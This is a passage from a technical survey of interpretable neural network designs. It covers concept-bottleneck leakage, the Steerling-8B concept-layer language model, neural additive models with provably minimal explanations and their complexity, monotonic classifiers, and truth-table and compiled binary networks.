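where ĉᵢ is the unit's output, cᵢ the true concept and y the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the part of it that knowing the concept removes. A score of 0.05 means that the unit removes 5 percentage points more of the uncertainty than the true concept would. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the average over concepts for four architectures, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic variant scored 0.108. An energy-based variant scored only 0.002, but it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so it had no need to leak.

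Information could still leak when the score is zero, because the formula measures each concept separately. For example, two units could each carry a bit that looks random on its own but gives the label when combined with the other.

### How well the repairs work

The most direct fix is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. This removes the small differences between "fur" and "tail", and Havasi and colleagues consider such "hard" concepts resistant to leakage. But rounding alone is not enough. Eight binary units can encode any of 200 species, so a network with 112 of them could still pass on the species by getting a few concepts wrong. Havasi and colleagues therefore also train the two halves separately on true labels, so that training does not reward such a code.

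Hard concepts lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the label predictor lacks information it needs. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of a few unnamed binary units that learn whatever the named concepts leave out. They also let the network use earlier concept predictions when predicting each new one, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with scales has no fur. They report that these changes make hard-concept networks competitive with leaky ones and greatly improve concept accuracy.

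With the side channel, part of the prediction comes from units nobody has named. A user who needs a full explanation can average the side channel out, but the prediction will be less accurate. Havasi and colleagues also estimate a completeness score, the share of the useful information about the label that the named concepts contain. A low score indicates that important concepts are missing, but the score is estimated from trained networks and is not a proven bound.

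Simply adding spare units to a jointly trained network works less well. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the task with three numbers, the spare unit did not consistently learn the missing sign, and it sometimes picked up information about the two named concepts instead. They also tested concept whitening, which makes the units uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from units assigned to others, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. They recommend penalising the information that units share when the concepts are independent, but warn that one unit could still mix several concepts.

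Other proposals restrict the paths that information can take. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond the best possible from the true concepts, which for the odd-or-even digits would be 19 percentage points. It reports less leakage when the architecture fixes which concepts may influence which labels and other concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models how concepts occur together and tests for leakage in two ways. One test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that anything useful the network still learns from them must come from leakage. The other replaces the units' outputs with the true concept values, which lowers accuracy if the label predictor relied on anything else. The new model showed no sign of leakage in either test, while an earlier design that uses no human concept labels leaked strongly.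 These results are good reasons to trust one architecture over another, but they still come from tests on samples.

### Known features in place of learned concepts

Pointwise-interpretable Networks, or PiNets, avoid misnamed concepts by not learning any. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that self-explaining networks multiply the outputs of two black boxes, one for the concepts and one for the weights. A PiNet keeps only the second. Its output is

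f(x) = a + b · Σ πᵢ(x)zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are features that the user chooses and already understands, such as pixel brightness, and a deep network computes the coefficients πᵢ(x). Each term then has a known meaning, and the sum is exact.

The problem is now with the coefficients, because a network could first work out the answer and then spread it over the pixels in any pattern that gives the right total. Lobet and Chiaromonte observed this in a task that involved detecting triangles in synthetic images. A PiNet with a simple layer for computing coefficients classified accurately, but its coefficients picked out the triangles hardly better than chance. PiNets that computed their coefficients through layers preserving the image's spatial layout picked them out much better. Showing the network the correct pixels for 25 images, 3% of the training set, improved the explanations substantially.

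A PiNet trained on satellite images to predict only the number of flooded pixels still produced coefficients that formed usable flood maps. The overlap between these maps and hand-drawn ones, as a share of their combined area, was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a network trained on the hand-drawn maps. In the triangle experiments, PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks. They also have the same what-if problem as self-explaining networks, since changing a pixel can change every coefficient.

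### A language model with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs has put a concept layer into a language model with eight billion parameters. It announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and claimed that the model can trace any token (a word or piece of a word) to the input context, human-understandable concepts and the training data. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

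The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores every possible token. Each token's score is the sum of one contribution per concept plus a residual, the part no concept accounts for. To get labels, Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained a model to annotate more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The network also has concept units without labels, which act as a side channel. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of concepts that researchers later identified among the model's representations, including British spelling and broken Unicode characters. Researchers named these concepts post hoc, as people do with the features of sparse autoencoders.

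The three kinds of tracing support different claims:

- For concepts, the sum is exact, so it correctly predicts how editing one unit changes the scores at that step. Once the edit changes a word, the network processes different text, and the sum for the earlier step no longer predicts what follows.
- For input, the method replaces one token with a mask and measures the change in the score. The model saw masks throughout training, so this is a fair test of one token, though not of several together.
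- For training data, the method finds passages that the model represents similarly to its output. Guide Labs states that this shows similarity and not that those passages caused the output.

A forum poster discussing *Steerling-8B* objected that training units to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this, because every nonzero contribution changes the score, but it does not show that the labels are right. Guide Labs concedes the point and gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would still predict the effect of changing that unit, but the label would describe the unit incompletely.

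Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Differences in data and design also contribute to that gap, so it does not isolate the effect of the concept layer. To measure that effect, Guide Labs compared smaller models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computation, and found a small penalty that stays constant with scale. At eight billion parameters, the layer makes up 4% of the model. The Guide Labs software package lets outsiders run the model and recompute its sums, but it does not include the training code, so they cannot repeat the training comparison from the package alone.

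## Additive networks and the cost of letting inputs interact

In a concept layer the sum is exact, but each term comes from a deep network that reads the whole input, so a term may not measure what its name suggests. A neural additive model (NAM) removes this doubt by letting each term read only one input feature. Its score is

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where b is a constant and each fᵢ is a small neural network whose only input is feature i. A classifier outputs "yes" when the score is at least 0. In a loan model, one network might convert income into points, another might convert existing debt into points, and the model would add them up.

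The architecture guarantees that a plot of fᵢ shows the entire effect of feature i on the score. Changing the feature from u to v changes the score by fᵢ(v) − fᵢ(u), whatever the values of the other features. A linear model gives the same guarantee, but each fᵢ must be a straight line, while in a NAM it can be a curve. In a medical model, for example, body temperature's contribution to the score can decrease as the temperature moves away from 37 °C in either direction. Neither model can represent an interaction, such as debt mattering more when income is low.

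### Finding the smallest explanation

Suppose a NAM outputs "yes" for an input x, and the declared domain lets each feature move by at most ε. The score F(x) is then the margin, the amount the model can lose before its answer changes. The worst drop of feature i is the most that moving this feature can take away:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (the lowest value of fᵢ within ε of xᵢ).

As in a linear model, a set of features is sufficient exactly when the largest drops that the features outside it can cause add up to no more than the margin. But a neural network's curve can reach its lowest point anywhere in the range, so finding that point requires a verifier.

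Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, give an algorithm that returns a cardinally-minimal explanation in three steps:

1. For each feature separately, a verifier supplies a first interval that must contain the worst drop. The algorithm then asks whether the drop is above or below the middle of the interval, keeps the correct half, and repeats.
2. The halving stops as soon as no two features have overlapping intervals. The order of the drops is then certain, even though their exact values are not.
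3. The algorithm holds the m features with the largest drops and asks the verifier whether they suffice. A binary search finds the smallest m for which they do.

Suppose the margin is 1.0 and four features have worst drops of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. At first the verifier may have established only that the third drop lies between 0.35 and 0.6 and the fourth between 0.5 and 1.1. These intervals overlap, so the algorithm checks whether the fourth drop is above 0.8. It is, which narrows its interval to 0.8–1.1 and shows that it is larger than the third. Finally, freeing the three features with the smallest drops gives a total drop of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is within the margin, but freeing all four gives 1.8, so the explanation is the fourth feature alone.

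An ordinary greedy search that tries the fourth feature first would free it, because 0.9 is also within the margin. That leaves only 0.1 of the margin, less than any other drop, so the search has to keep the remaining three features. Its answer is subset-minimal but three times as large.

An exchange argument shows that sorting the features by worst drop is enough. Swapping a feature in a sufficient set for one outside it with a larger worst drop reduces the total drop of the free features, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating such swaps turns any sufficient set of m features into the set of the m features with the largest drops. If that set is not sufficient, no set of m or fewer features is, so the algorithm has to test only one set of each size. A general network has no such ranking, because how much one feature can lower the score depends on the values of the others.

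### How many verifier calls this takes

Bassan and colleagues describe the number of calls as logarithmic, while *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes it as linear in the worst case, because the two papers count different things.

The logarithmic figure counts rounds of parallel work. Each round halves every unresolved interval, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the interval's initial width to the gap between neighbouring drops. If the gap is a thousandth of the width, ten rounds are enough. With 23 features, that means up to 230 calls, but each is on a tiny one-input network, and 23 processors can share them. The final search adds about five calls on the whole model.

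The linear figure covers models in which two worst drops are almost equal. The halving may then have to determine every binary digit of both drops, and the number of digits can grow in proportion to the number of bits needed to write down the model. In the trained NAMs, the sorting never needed precision finer than about 10⁻⁸, and three calls per feature were often enough. Even the linear figure is far lower than the figure for general networks, where finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many calls.

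A single call can still be hard in the worst case, even though it involves a function of only one number. Bassan and colleagues show that a ReLU network of modest size can extract many binary digits from one input between 0 and 1, use them as the truth values of a logical formula, and output a score that depends on how many of the formula's clauses they satisfy. Finding the extreme value of this function means solving the formula. Nobody expects training to produce such a function.

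*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) works out when additive models are computationally easy to explain. It compares neural components with boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) and with cubic splines, the smooth curves that statisticians traditionally use in additive models. The table gives the difficulty of checking whether a set of features is sufficient. Finding a smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time in the same cases and is at least coNP-hard in the others.

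| Values each feature can take | Splines | Neural networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | polynomial | polynomial |
| Any step on a long discrete scale | polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Any real number in a range | polynomial | coNP-hard |

When an input has only a short list of possible values, one can run each component on every value and note the lowest output. The lowest output of a spline is easy to find on any range because each piece is a cubic, whose lowest point is at an end of the piece or where the slope is zero. The researchers were surprised that the difficulty depends on the type of input, since for decision trees, tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks the same questions are equally hard on all three types.

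A feature is redundant if it never changes the answer on any input. Redundancy is hard to check when features take discrete values, because the other features can produce exponentially many totals, and the feature matters if any of them falls close enough to the threshold. With continuous splines, the totals fill an interval, so checking its two ends answers the question in polynomial time. SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for splines. If the features are independent and the additive model predicts a number, each score is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ, so it is easy to compute whenever that average is. For a yes-or-no classifier with the same curves, computing the scores is as hard as the counting problems in #P. Storing the model's coefficients at lower precision makes the computation tractable when each feature has a short list of values.

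### Tests against greedy search and against plots

Bassan and colleagues trained NAMs on three tabular datasets, giving each feature's network hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. They compared their algorithm with two greedy searches that used the same verifier, α,β-CROWN. One search tried the features in the dataset's order, and the other tried the least sensitive features first. The entries are averages over 50 inputs.

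| Dataset | Features | New algorithm | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 20 | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 23 | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm gave the smallest explanations, as it is guaranteed to do when every search finishes, but the size of its advantage varied. On the credit data, greedy search with a sensible order came within a tenth of a feature of the optimum. On the HELOC data, the new algorithm was slower than both greedy searches, so the paper's general claim of faster computation holds for only two of the three datasets. On the breast-cancer data, the average greedy search times exceeded the limit of 600 seconds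 per input, so most of those searches probably ran out of time and kept features they could otherwise have dropped.

Explanation size also depends on the radius ε. On the breast-cancer data, the average explanation grew from 4.0 features at ε = 0.01 (the setting in the table) to 9.8 at ε = 0.5 (the setting for the other two datasets).

People usually interpret a NAM by sampling points along each curve and inspecting the plots. Bassan and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead. First, even when the plotted curves are accurate, a reader may look only at the input's own position on them. In an example from the HELOC data, feature 1 makes such a large positive contribution that it might seem to guarantee a positive answer by itself, but small changes in feature 15 or 18 can reverse the answer. Second, a curve may have a narrow dip between two sampled points. In their illustration, every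 feature except the first seems to contribute only positive amounts, so fixing feature 1 seems to guarantee a "yes", but an unsampled dip in feature 2's curve is deep enough to make the answer "no".

To see how often sampling fails in practice, they replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only 5 to 7 seconds per explanation and gave smaller sets, averaging 2.7 features on the credit data and 3.0 on the HELOC data. The verifier confirmed only 31% of the credit sets and 25% of the HELOC sets. Hidden dips may not be the only cause, because the replaced calls included the final checks on the whole model, and 1,000 points can cover very little of a space in which a dozen or more features vary together. The experiment therefore shows that sampled explanations are unreliable, but not that the plots are wrong 70% of the time.

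### Why interactions bring the difficulty back

An obvious way to make a NAM more expressive is to add terms that read several features at once. An any-order additive model has the form

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T),

where each T is a small group of features and the network f_T reads only that group. The order of the model is the size of its largest group. A plain NAM has order 1, and a model with a term for "debt and income together" has order 2.

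The sum is still exact, but adding up each feature's worst drop no longer gives the worst total drop. If income appears in two terms, the value that lowers one term most may raise the other, and income can have only one value at a time. Changing two features in the same term may also lower the output even when changing either one alone would not.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues state in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard once models may have interactions of some fixed order that doesn't depend on the number of features. This is the same level of difficulty as for unrestricted networks. The theorem is correct, but the published proof has a gap. The proof starts from a logic problem in which every clause has at most d conditions and one clause mentions every variable. Such a problem has at most d variables, so a computer can solve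 it quickly by trying every case.

A different construction closes the gap. A standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is to decide whether the first player in a two-player game can guarantee a win. The first player sets n switches, and the opponent then sets some further variables. The first player wins if at least one clause on a given list holds, where each clause has at most three conditions.

The encoding uses a model with two binary features for each switch, one meaning "on" and one meaning "off", and one feature for each of the opponent's variables. Each clause becomes a term that adds 1 to the score when the clause holds, and the constant is −½, so the score is positive when any clause holds. Another term for each switch subtracts a large penalty when its "on" and "off" features are both 0. In the input to be explained, all the switch features equal 1 and the opponent's variables are set so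 that at least one clause holds.

An explanation with n features must include exactly one feature from every switch, because otherwise some switch could incur the penalty. Choosing the explanation therefore amounts to choosing how to set the switches, and checking it means considering every move by the opponent. Each term involves at most three features, and a standard trick reduces the three-feature terms to pairs by adding helper features that incur a penalty unless they equal the product of two others. Pairwise interactions are therefore enough to make the problem hard.

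### Giving each term its own copy of a feature

One way around this result is to require a stronger property than sufficiency. Refaeli and colleagues call a set of features strongly sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the free features take, even when the same feature takes different values in different terms. This condition covers every real input and many impossible ones, in which a feature has more than one value at once. Every strongly sufficient set is therefore sufficient, but some sufficient sets are not strongly sufficient.

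The paper gives an example with three binary features and two terms, one that uses features 1 and 2 and one that uses features 2 and 3. The input is (1, 0, 1), and the proposed explanation holds features 1 and 3 at 1, leaving only feature 2 free.

| Value of feature 2 | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Both sums are positive, so the set is sufficient. Under strong sufficiency, the first term may use 0 and the second may use 1, which gives −2 − 2 = −4. The set is therefore not strongly sufficient, although no real input can produce this score.

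Once the terms can take their values independently, sufficiency can again be checked by addition. Each term has its own worst drop for each combination of free features, and a set is strongly sufficient exactly when these drops add up to no more than the margin. In the example, the first term is already at its lowest value and cannot drop, but the second can drop by 5, which is more than the margin of 1.

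Sorting no longer finds the best set, because a feature may appear in many terms and affect each differently. The algorithm instead uses a solver for integer programs, which are optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. A verifier first bounds the worst drop of every term for every combination of free features. A model with 22 features and a term for each feature and each pair has 715 such drops. The solver then looks for the smallest set of features to hold fixed, once with the upper bounds and once with the lower bounds. The set found with the upper bounds is valid, and no valid set can be smaller than the one found with the lower bounds. If the two sets are the same size, the first is optimal. Otherwise the verifier tightens the bounds and the solver tries again.

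The number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model. Integer programming is NP-hard, so a round can be slow, but solvers handle many large practical cases well.

### Keeping the interactions in small clusters

The other way around the hardness result is to keep ordinary sufficiency and restrict the model. Two features belong to the same cluster if they share a term, directly or through a chain of other features. No term spans two clusters, so one can merge all the terms in a cluster into a single larger term. The merged terms share no features, so giving each term its own copies of its features changes nothing, and strong sufficiency becomes the same as ordinary sufficiency. The same algorithm then returns an explanation that is cardinally-minimal under ordinary sufficiency.

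In the three-feature example, merging puts all three features in one cluster. The merged term has to use a single value for feature 2, so its score is always 1 and its worst drop is 0. The algorithm therefore correctly accepts features 1 and 3 as sufficient.

The amount of computation depends on the largest cluster, because a cluster of s features has 2ˢ − 1 combinations to bound, or 15 for four features. If a model has a term for every pair of 22 features, they all form one cluster with more than four million combinations. A long chain, in which feature 1 interacts with 2, 2 with 3 and so on, has the same effect, even though no feature interacts with more than two others. The designer therefore has to limit the size of the clusters as well as the number of features in each interaction.

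### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, with two models of order 2 per dataset and ε = 0.1. One model had a term for every pair of features, and they explained it with strong sufficiency. The other had sparse interactions in small clusters. The table gives the average explanation size as a percentage of all features. "Greedy" means the better of two greedy searches, one in a fixed order and one that tried the least sensitive features first.

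| Dataset | All pairs: strong sufficiency | All pairs: greedy | Sparse: exact | Sparse: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| California Housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| German Credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
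| Heart Disease | 29.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| HELOC | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

Strong sufficiency gave smaller explanations than greedy search on only four of the nine datasets. Its main advantage was speed, as it was faster on eight of the nine, often by a wide margin. On COMPAS, it averaged 26 seconds, while the faster greedy search averaged half an hour. The exact method for sparse models gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets, though by very little on Breast Cancer and California Housing, and it was the fastest on seven.

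Time limits inflate some of the greedy results. On HELOC and German Credit with all pairs, the greedy searches took close to the one-hour limit per input on average. The gap also narrows with a better baseline, VeriX+, which tries to free whole blocks of features with one call. On Adult, its explanations were about the same size as the strong-sufficiency explanations (25.5% of features against 25.7%). However, VeriX+ finished on 7,562 of the 9,769 test inputs with a median time of 332 seconds, while strong sufficiency finished on 9,665 with a median of 18 seconds.

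To see what strong sufficiency costs in size, the researchers found the true smallest explanations by brute force, which they could complete only on the two datasets with eight features. On Diabetes, the true minimum averaged 0.62 features and strong sufficiency gave 0.82. On California Housing, the figures were 1.26 and 1.57. (An average below 1 means that for many inputs no change within the radius could alter the prediction, so the empty set sufficed.)

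This difference matters when someone reads a single explanation. For one patient in the Heart Disease data, the model predicted no disease, and the algorithm returned five features: chest-pain type, resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of one segment of the ECG, and thalassemia status. Greedy search returned eight. The paper states that no explanation with four or fewer features exists for this patient, but the method proves only that no smaller *strongly* sufficient set exists, so a smaller set might still be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

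Explanations also get larger when the declared domain gets larger. When the researchers let the continuous features in the Heart Disease data take any value in the range of the training data, the average strong-sufficiency explanation grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

### What additivity costs in accuracy

These models are modestly more accurate than plain NAMs on the four datasets where the two are compared directly, though the abstract describes them as much more accurate. The table shows three of these datasets, with the average size of an explanation and the average time to compute it.

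| Dataset | Plain NAM | All pairs, strong sufficiency | Sparse pairs, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 86.2%; 1.2 features, 6 s | 88.9%; 1.6 features, 72 s | 87.8%; 1.3 features, 50 s |
| COMPAS | 66.5%; 3.7 features, 4 s | 67.4%; 6.6 features, 26 s | 68.0%; 2.6 features, 40 s |
| Heart Disease | 85.2%; 2.9 features, 1 s | 85.2%; 3.8 features, 131 s | 85.2%; 2.5 features, 183 s |

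On the fourth dataset, Bike Sharing, accuracy also rose with interactions, but the average time rose from under 2 seconds for the plain NAM to 61 seconds for all pairs and 243 seconds for sparse pairs. The gain on California Housing is reliable because the test set has over 4,000 examples. The largest gain on COMPAS is about 16 more correct answers out of 1,056, and on Heart Disease interactions did not change accuracy.

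Larger groups of interacting features soon become impractical. In sparse models of Bike Sharing, moving from order 2 to order 3 raised accuracy from 91.6% to 91.8%, and order 4 raised it to 93.0%. The average time rose from 4 minutes to 15, then to nearly an hour, and at order 4 the algorithm produced a usable explanation within the time limit for only 32% of the inputs. The order-2 model with every pair reached 92.3%, so restricting the interactions to small clusters itself lowered accuracy.

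The researchers also tested whether small clusters arise when the data determine the interactions. They trained an ordinary network, detected its most important interactions, and built an additive model from those alone. On Diabetes and Heart Disease, the largest clusters had only three or four features, and the algorithm explained every test input. The additive models were less accurate than the original networks, at 72.7% against 75.3% on Diabetes and 83.6% against 86.9% on Heart Disease. The test sets are small, so these gaps correspond to only four patients on Diabetes and two on Heart Disease.

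Comparing accuracy across papers is risky. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* reports 94.9% accuracy for a plain NAM on its credit data, while the order-2 models reach 72.5% on German Credit. The two datasets appear to be the same, since both have 1,000 applicants and 20 features. A plain NAM is very unlikely to beat a more flexible model by 22 points, so the two papers probably measured accuracy differently.

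Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, offer further evidence that additive networks can lose little accuracy on tabular data. Their network, SparXnet, selects a few features during training and learns one curve for each. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of ordinary networks on six datasets, including heart disease, credit risk and customer churn. The guarantee in the title is a bound on how many training examples the model needs to predict well on new data, not a proof about an explanation. The bound grows in proportion to the number of selected features but only logarithmically with the number available. SparXnet selects the feature for each curve by giving one feature a weight close to 1 and the rest weights close to 0. Unless those small weights are exactly 0, each curve's input is a slight mixture of features, and a proof that a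 set of features suffices has to account for the mixture.

All of this evidence comes from tables with at most a few dozen meaningful columns. An additive model of a photograph would have to score each pixel without regard to its neighbours, so these results are not evidence about images or text.

### Monotonic models: free interactions, few model calls

Another restriction lets any of the features interact but fixes the direction of each feature's effect. A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature, with the others held constant, can never lower the predicted class. A simple way to build a monotonic network is to use only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations, such as the ReLU. If a feature should count against the outcome, the designer flips its sign first.

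*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that checking sufficiency then takes only two runs of the model and no verifier. The first run sets every free feature to its lowest possible value, and the second sets them all to their highest. Any other input that agrees with x on the held features lies between these two inputs, so its class lies between theirs. If both runs give the same class, the prediction is the same throughout the declared domain, which here is the full range of every free feature.

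Their example grades students from A to F on a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional research project, each marked out of 10. The final score is either 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework or the project mark, whichever is higher, and an A needs at least 9. Because of the "whichever is higher", the project's effect depends on the other marks, so the model is not additive. One student has marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0, which give a score of 9.5 and an A. The greedy search tries to free each mark in turn:

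| Mark tested | Grade at the lowest values | Grade at the highest values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | keep |
| Exam | E | A | keep |
| Homework | A | A | free |
| Project | A | A | free |

When the search tests the project mark, the homework mark is already free, so the lowest case has both at 0 and the highest has both at 10. The resulting explanation is that 10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam guarantee an A. Finding it took eight runs of the model, two for each feature. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it works for a network of any size, provided the classifier is monotonic in every feature. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also covers the opposite procedure, which finds a minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction. For this student, the quiz mark alone is such a set, and so is the exam mark.

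Like other greedy searches, this one guarantees only a subset-minimal result. Bassan and colleagues point out that monotonic networks and NAMs have opposite strengths. In a monotonic network, checking a set is easy but finding the smallest one is hard. For example, a monotonic rule might output "yes" if every team in a company has at least one member on duty, where people can belong to several teams. When everyone is on duty, a smallest explanation is a smallest group that includes someone from every team, and finding one is NP-hard. In a NAM, checking a set requires a verifier, but sorting then finds the smallest set.

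Monotonicity also rules out some relationships that a NAM can represent. A monotonic model can use the interaction between debt and income, as long as more debt always counts against the applicant. But it cannot learn that a body temperature of 37 °C is better than both 34 °C and 40 °C, which a NAM can express with a single curve.

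## Few inputs: networks and units small enough to enumerate

The one-input parts of an additive network need a verifier when their inputs are continuous, but anyone can check a unit with a few binary inputs by listing its output for every input combination. A unit with nine binary inputs has only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and the resulting table describes the unit exactly, however complicated its weights are.

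### From a filter's weights to a rule

Truth table networks apply this idea to convolutional networks, which slide the same small unit, called a filter, along the input. Each filter reads at most nine binary inputs and outputs 0 or 1. A filter may contain layers of real-valued weights, but these don't affect the size of its truth table. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) turns these tables into readable rules.

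In an example adapted from theirs, a filter reads four binary inputs and computes the score

s = 4·max(0, 6x₁ − 5x₂ + 4x₃) − 5·max(0, 10x₀ − x₁) − 5·max(0, 4x₀ + 4x₁ + 3x₂) − 5·max(0, 10x₁ − x₂).

It outputs 1 if s is above 0. The formula is hard to interpret, but there are only 16 cases to work out:

| x₀, x₁ | x₂, x₃ = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | **16** | −15 | −15 |
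| 0, 1 | −46 | −30 | −76 | −60 |
| 1, 0 | −70 | −54 | −85 | −85 |
| 1, 1 | −111 | −95 | −141 | −125 |

Only one score is positive, so the filter computes "x₃, and not x₀, x₁ or x₂". When a table has several positive cases, the standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds a shortest equivalent formula.

The formula becomes a rule once the filter is at a particular position in the input. Suppose the input records, in order, whether a person is male, went to university, is married, was born in the US and was born in the UK. At its first position, the filter covers the first four features, and the rule is "born in the US, and not male, not university-educated and not married". At its second position, it covers the last four, and the rule is "born in the UK, and not university-educated, not married and not born in the US".

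The last condition is redundant, because nobody is born in both countries. Benamira and colleagues therefore mark the impossible rows of the table as "don't care", which lets the algorithm fill them in with whatever values make the formula shortest. This shortens the second rule to "born in the UK, and not university-educated or married". The shorter rule doesn't match the filter on an input that lists both birthplaces, so the declared domain now contains only inputs with at most one. The simplification is safe only if the network never receives an input outside that domain.

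The network's answer is a weighted vote of all the rules. A second simplification merges filters whose tables are nearly identical or nearly opposite. This changes the function slightly, so the shortened list of rules describes the merged network exactly but the original trained network only approximately. On the Adult income data, the two simplifications together reduced total rule length from 909 to 673 and accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%.

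### How many rules it takes

On tabular data, networks restricted to small filters lose little accuracy. Benamira and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the restricted network has an AUC of 0.742, against 0.732 for an ordinary deep network. On Adult the figures are 0.906 and 0.902, and on HELOC both are 0.800. On a hospital dataset about diabetes, the ordinary network is more accurate, at 60.3% against 58.4%.

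The rule lists vary widely in length. The next table compares a large and a small truth table network with a generalised linear rule model, which fits a weighted sum of rules without a neural network.

| Dataset | Large network | Small network | Generalised linear rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.7%, 42 rules | 66.4%, 13 rules | 68.5%, 16 rules |
| Adult | 85.1%, 288 rules | 84.2%, 130 rules | 85.2%, 16 rules |
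| HELOC | 73.3%, 807 rules | 72.7%, 82 rules | 73.2%, 104 rules |

The individual rules in the large networks are also long. On HELOC, their total length is 103,763, compared with 574 for the small network and 104 for the generalised linear model. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the generalised linear model offers the better trade-off, but they report that it failed to converge on two gene-expression datasets with more than 20,000 features each. Truth table networks could handle both datasets.

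A reader can learn something useful from a short list of rules. Benamira and colleagues could see from the rules of a small Adult model with 83.6% accuracy that it relied on patterns specific to the United States, and they expected it to do badly in South America. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin, 2023) describes a breast-cancer model with 24 rules, but also two gene-expression models that need 1,064 and 9,472. Each of those rules is exact and a reader could check any of them in minutes, but nobody will hold all 9,472 in mind.

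Programs can check long formulas, and researchers first designed truth table networks for formal verification. Every filter is a logical formula, so the whole network is too, and a SAT solver (a program that looks for an assignment making a formula true) can search it for counterexamples. That search can still be hard. A single layer of truth tables followed by a vote is an additive model with interactions among up to nine features, and pairwise interactions are enough to make a smallest sufficient explanation hard to find.

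Stacking layers also makes enumeration impractical, because a filter that reads nine filters from the layer below can depend on 81 inputs and so have 2⁸¹ cases.

*TT-Sparse* (2026), a later design, learns which few inputs each unit should use and is meant to produce smaller rule sets. Its units can compute only functions that a weighted sum with a threshold can represent, which rules out functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true". This restriction caused no practical loss in the paper's tests on tabular data. Someone still has to choose thresholds or an encoding to convert continuous features to binary ones before training.

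### Compiling a whole network into a diagram

A table cannot list all 2²⁵⁶ black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, but a more compact description sometimes can. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, build one from networks with binary inputs and step activations, which output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One of their example neurons outputs 1 when

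1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Either A or B is enough if C is 0, but the neuron needs both if C is 1. One can draw this rule as a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and merges branches that behave alike. Connecting the neurons' formulas gives a logic circuit for the whole network, and a compiler then turns the circuit into a single diagram of a related, more compact type.

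Many questions that are hard to answer from a network can be answered from such a diagram in time proportional to its size. These include counting how many ways of filling in the free features give "yes", which is hard even for a perceptron. The hard step is now compilation, which can take exponential time and produce an enormous diagram. If it succeeds, though, it only has to be done once, and the diagram can then be used to answer any number of questions.

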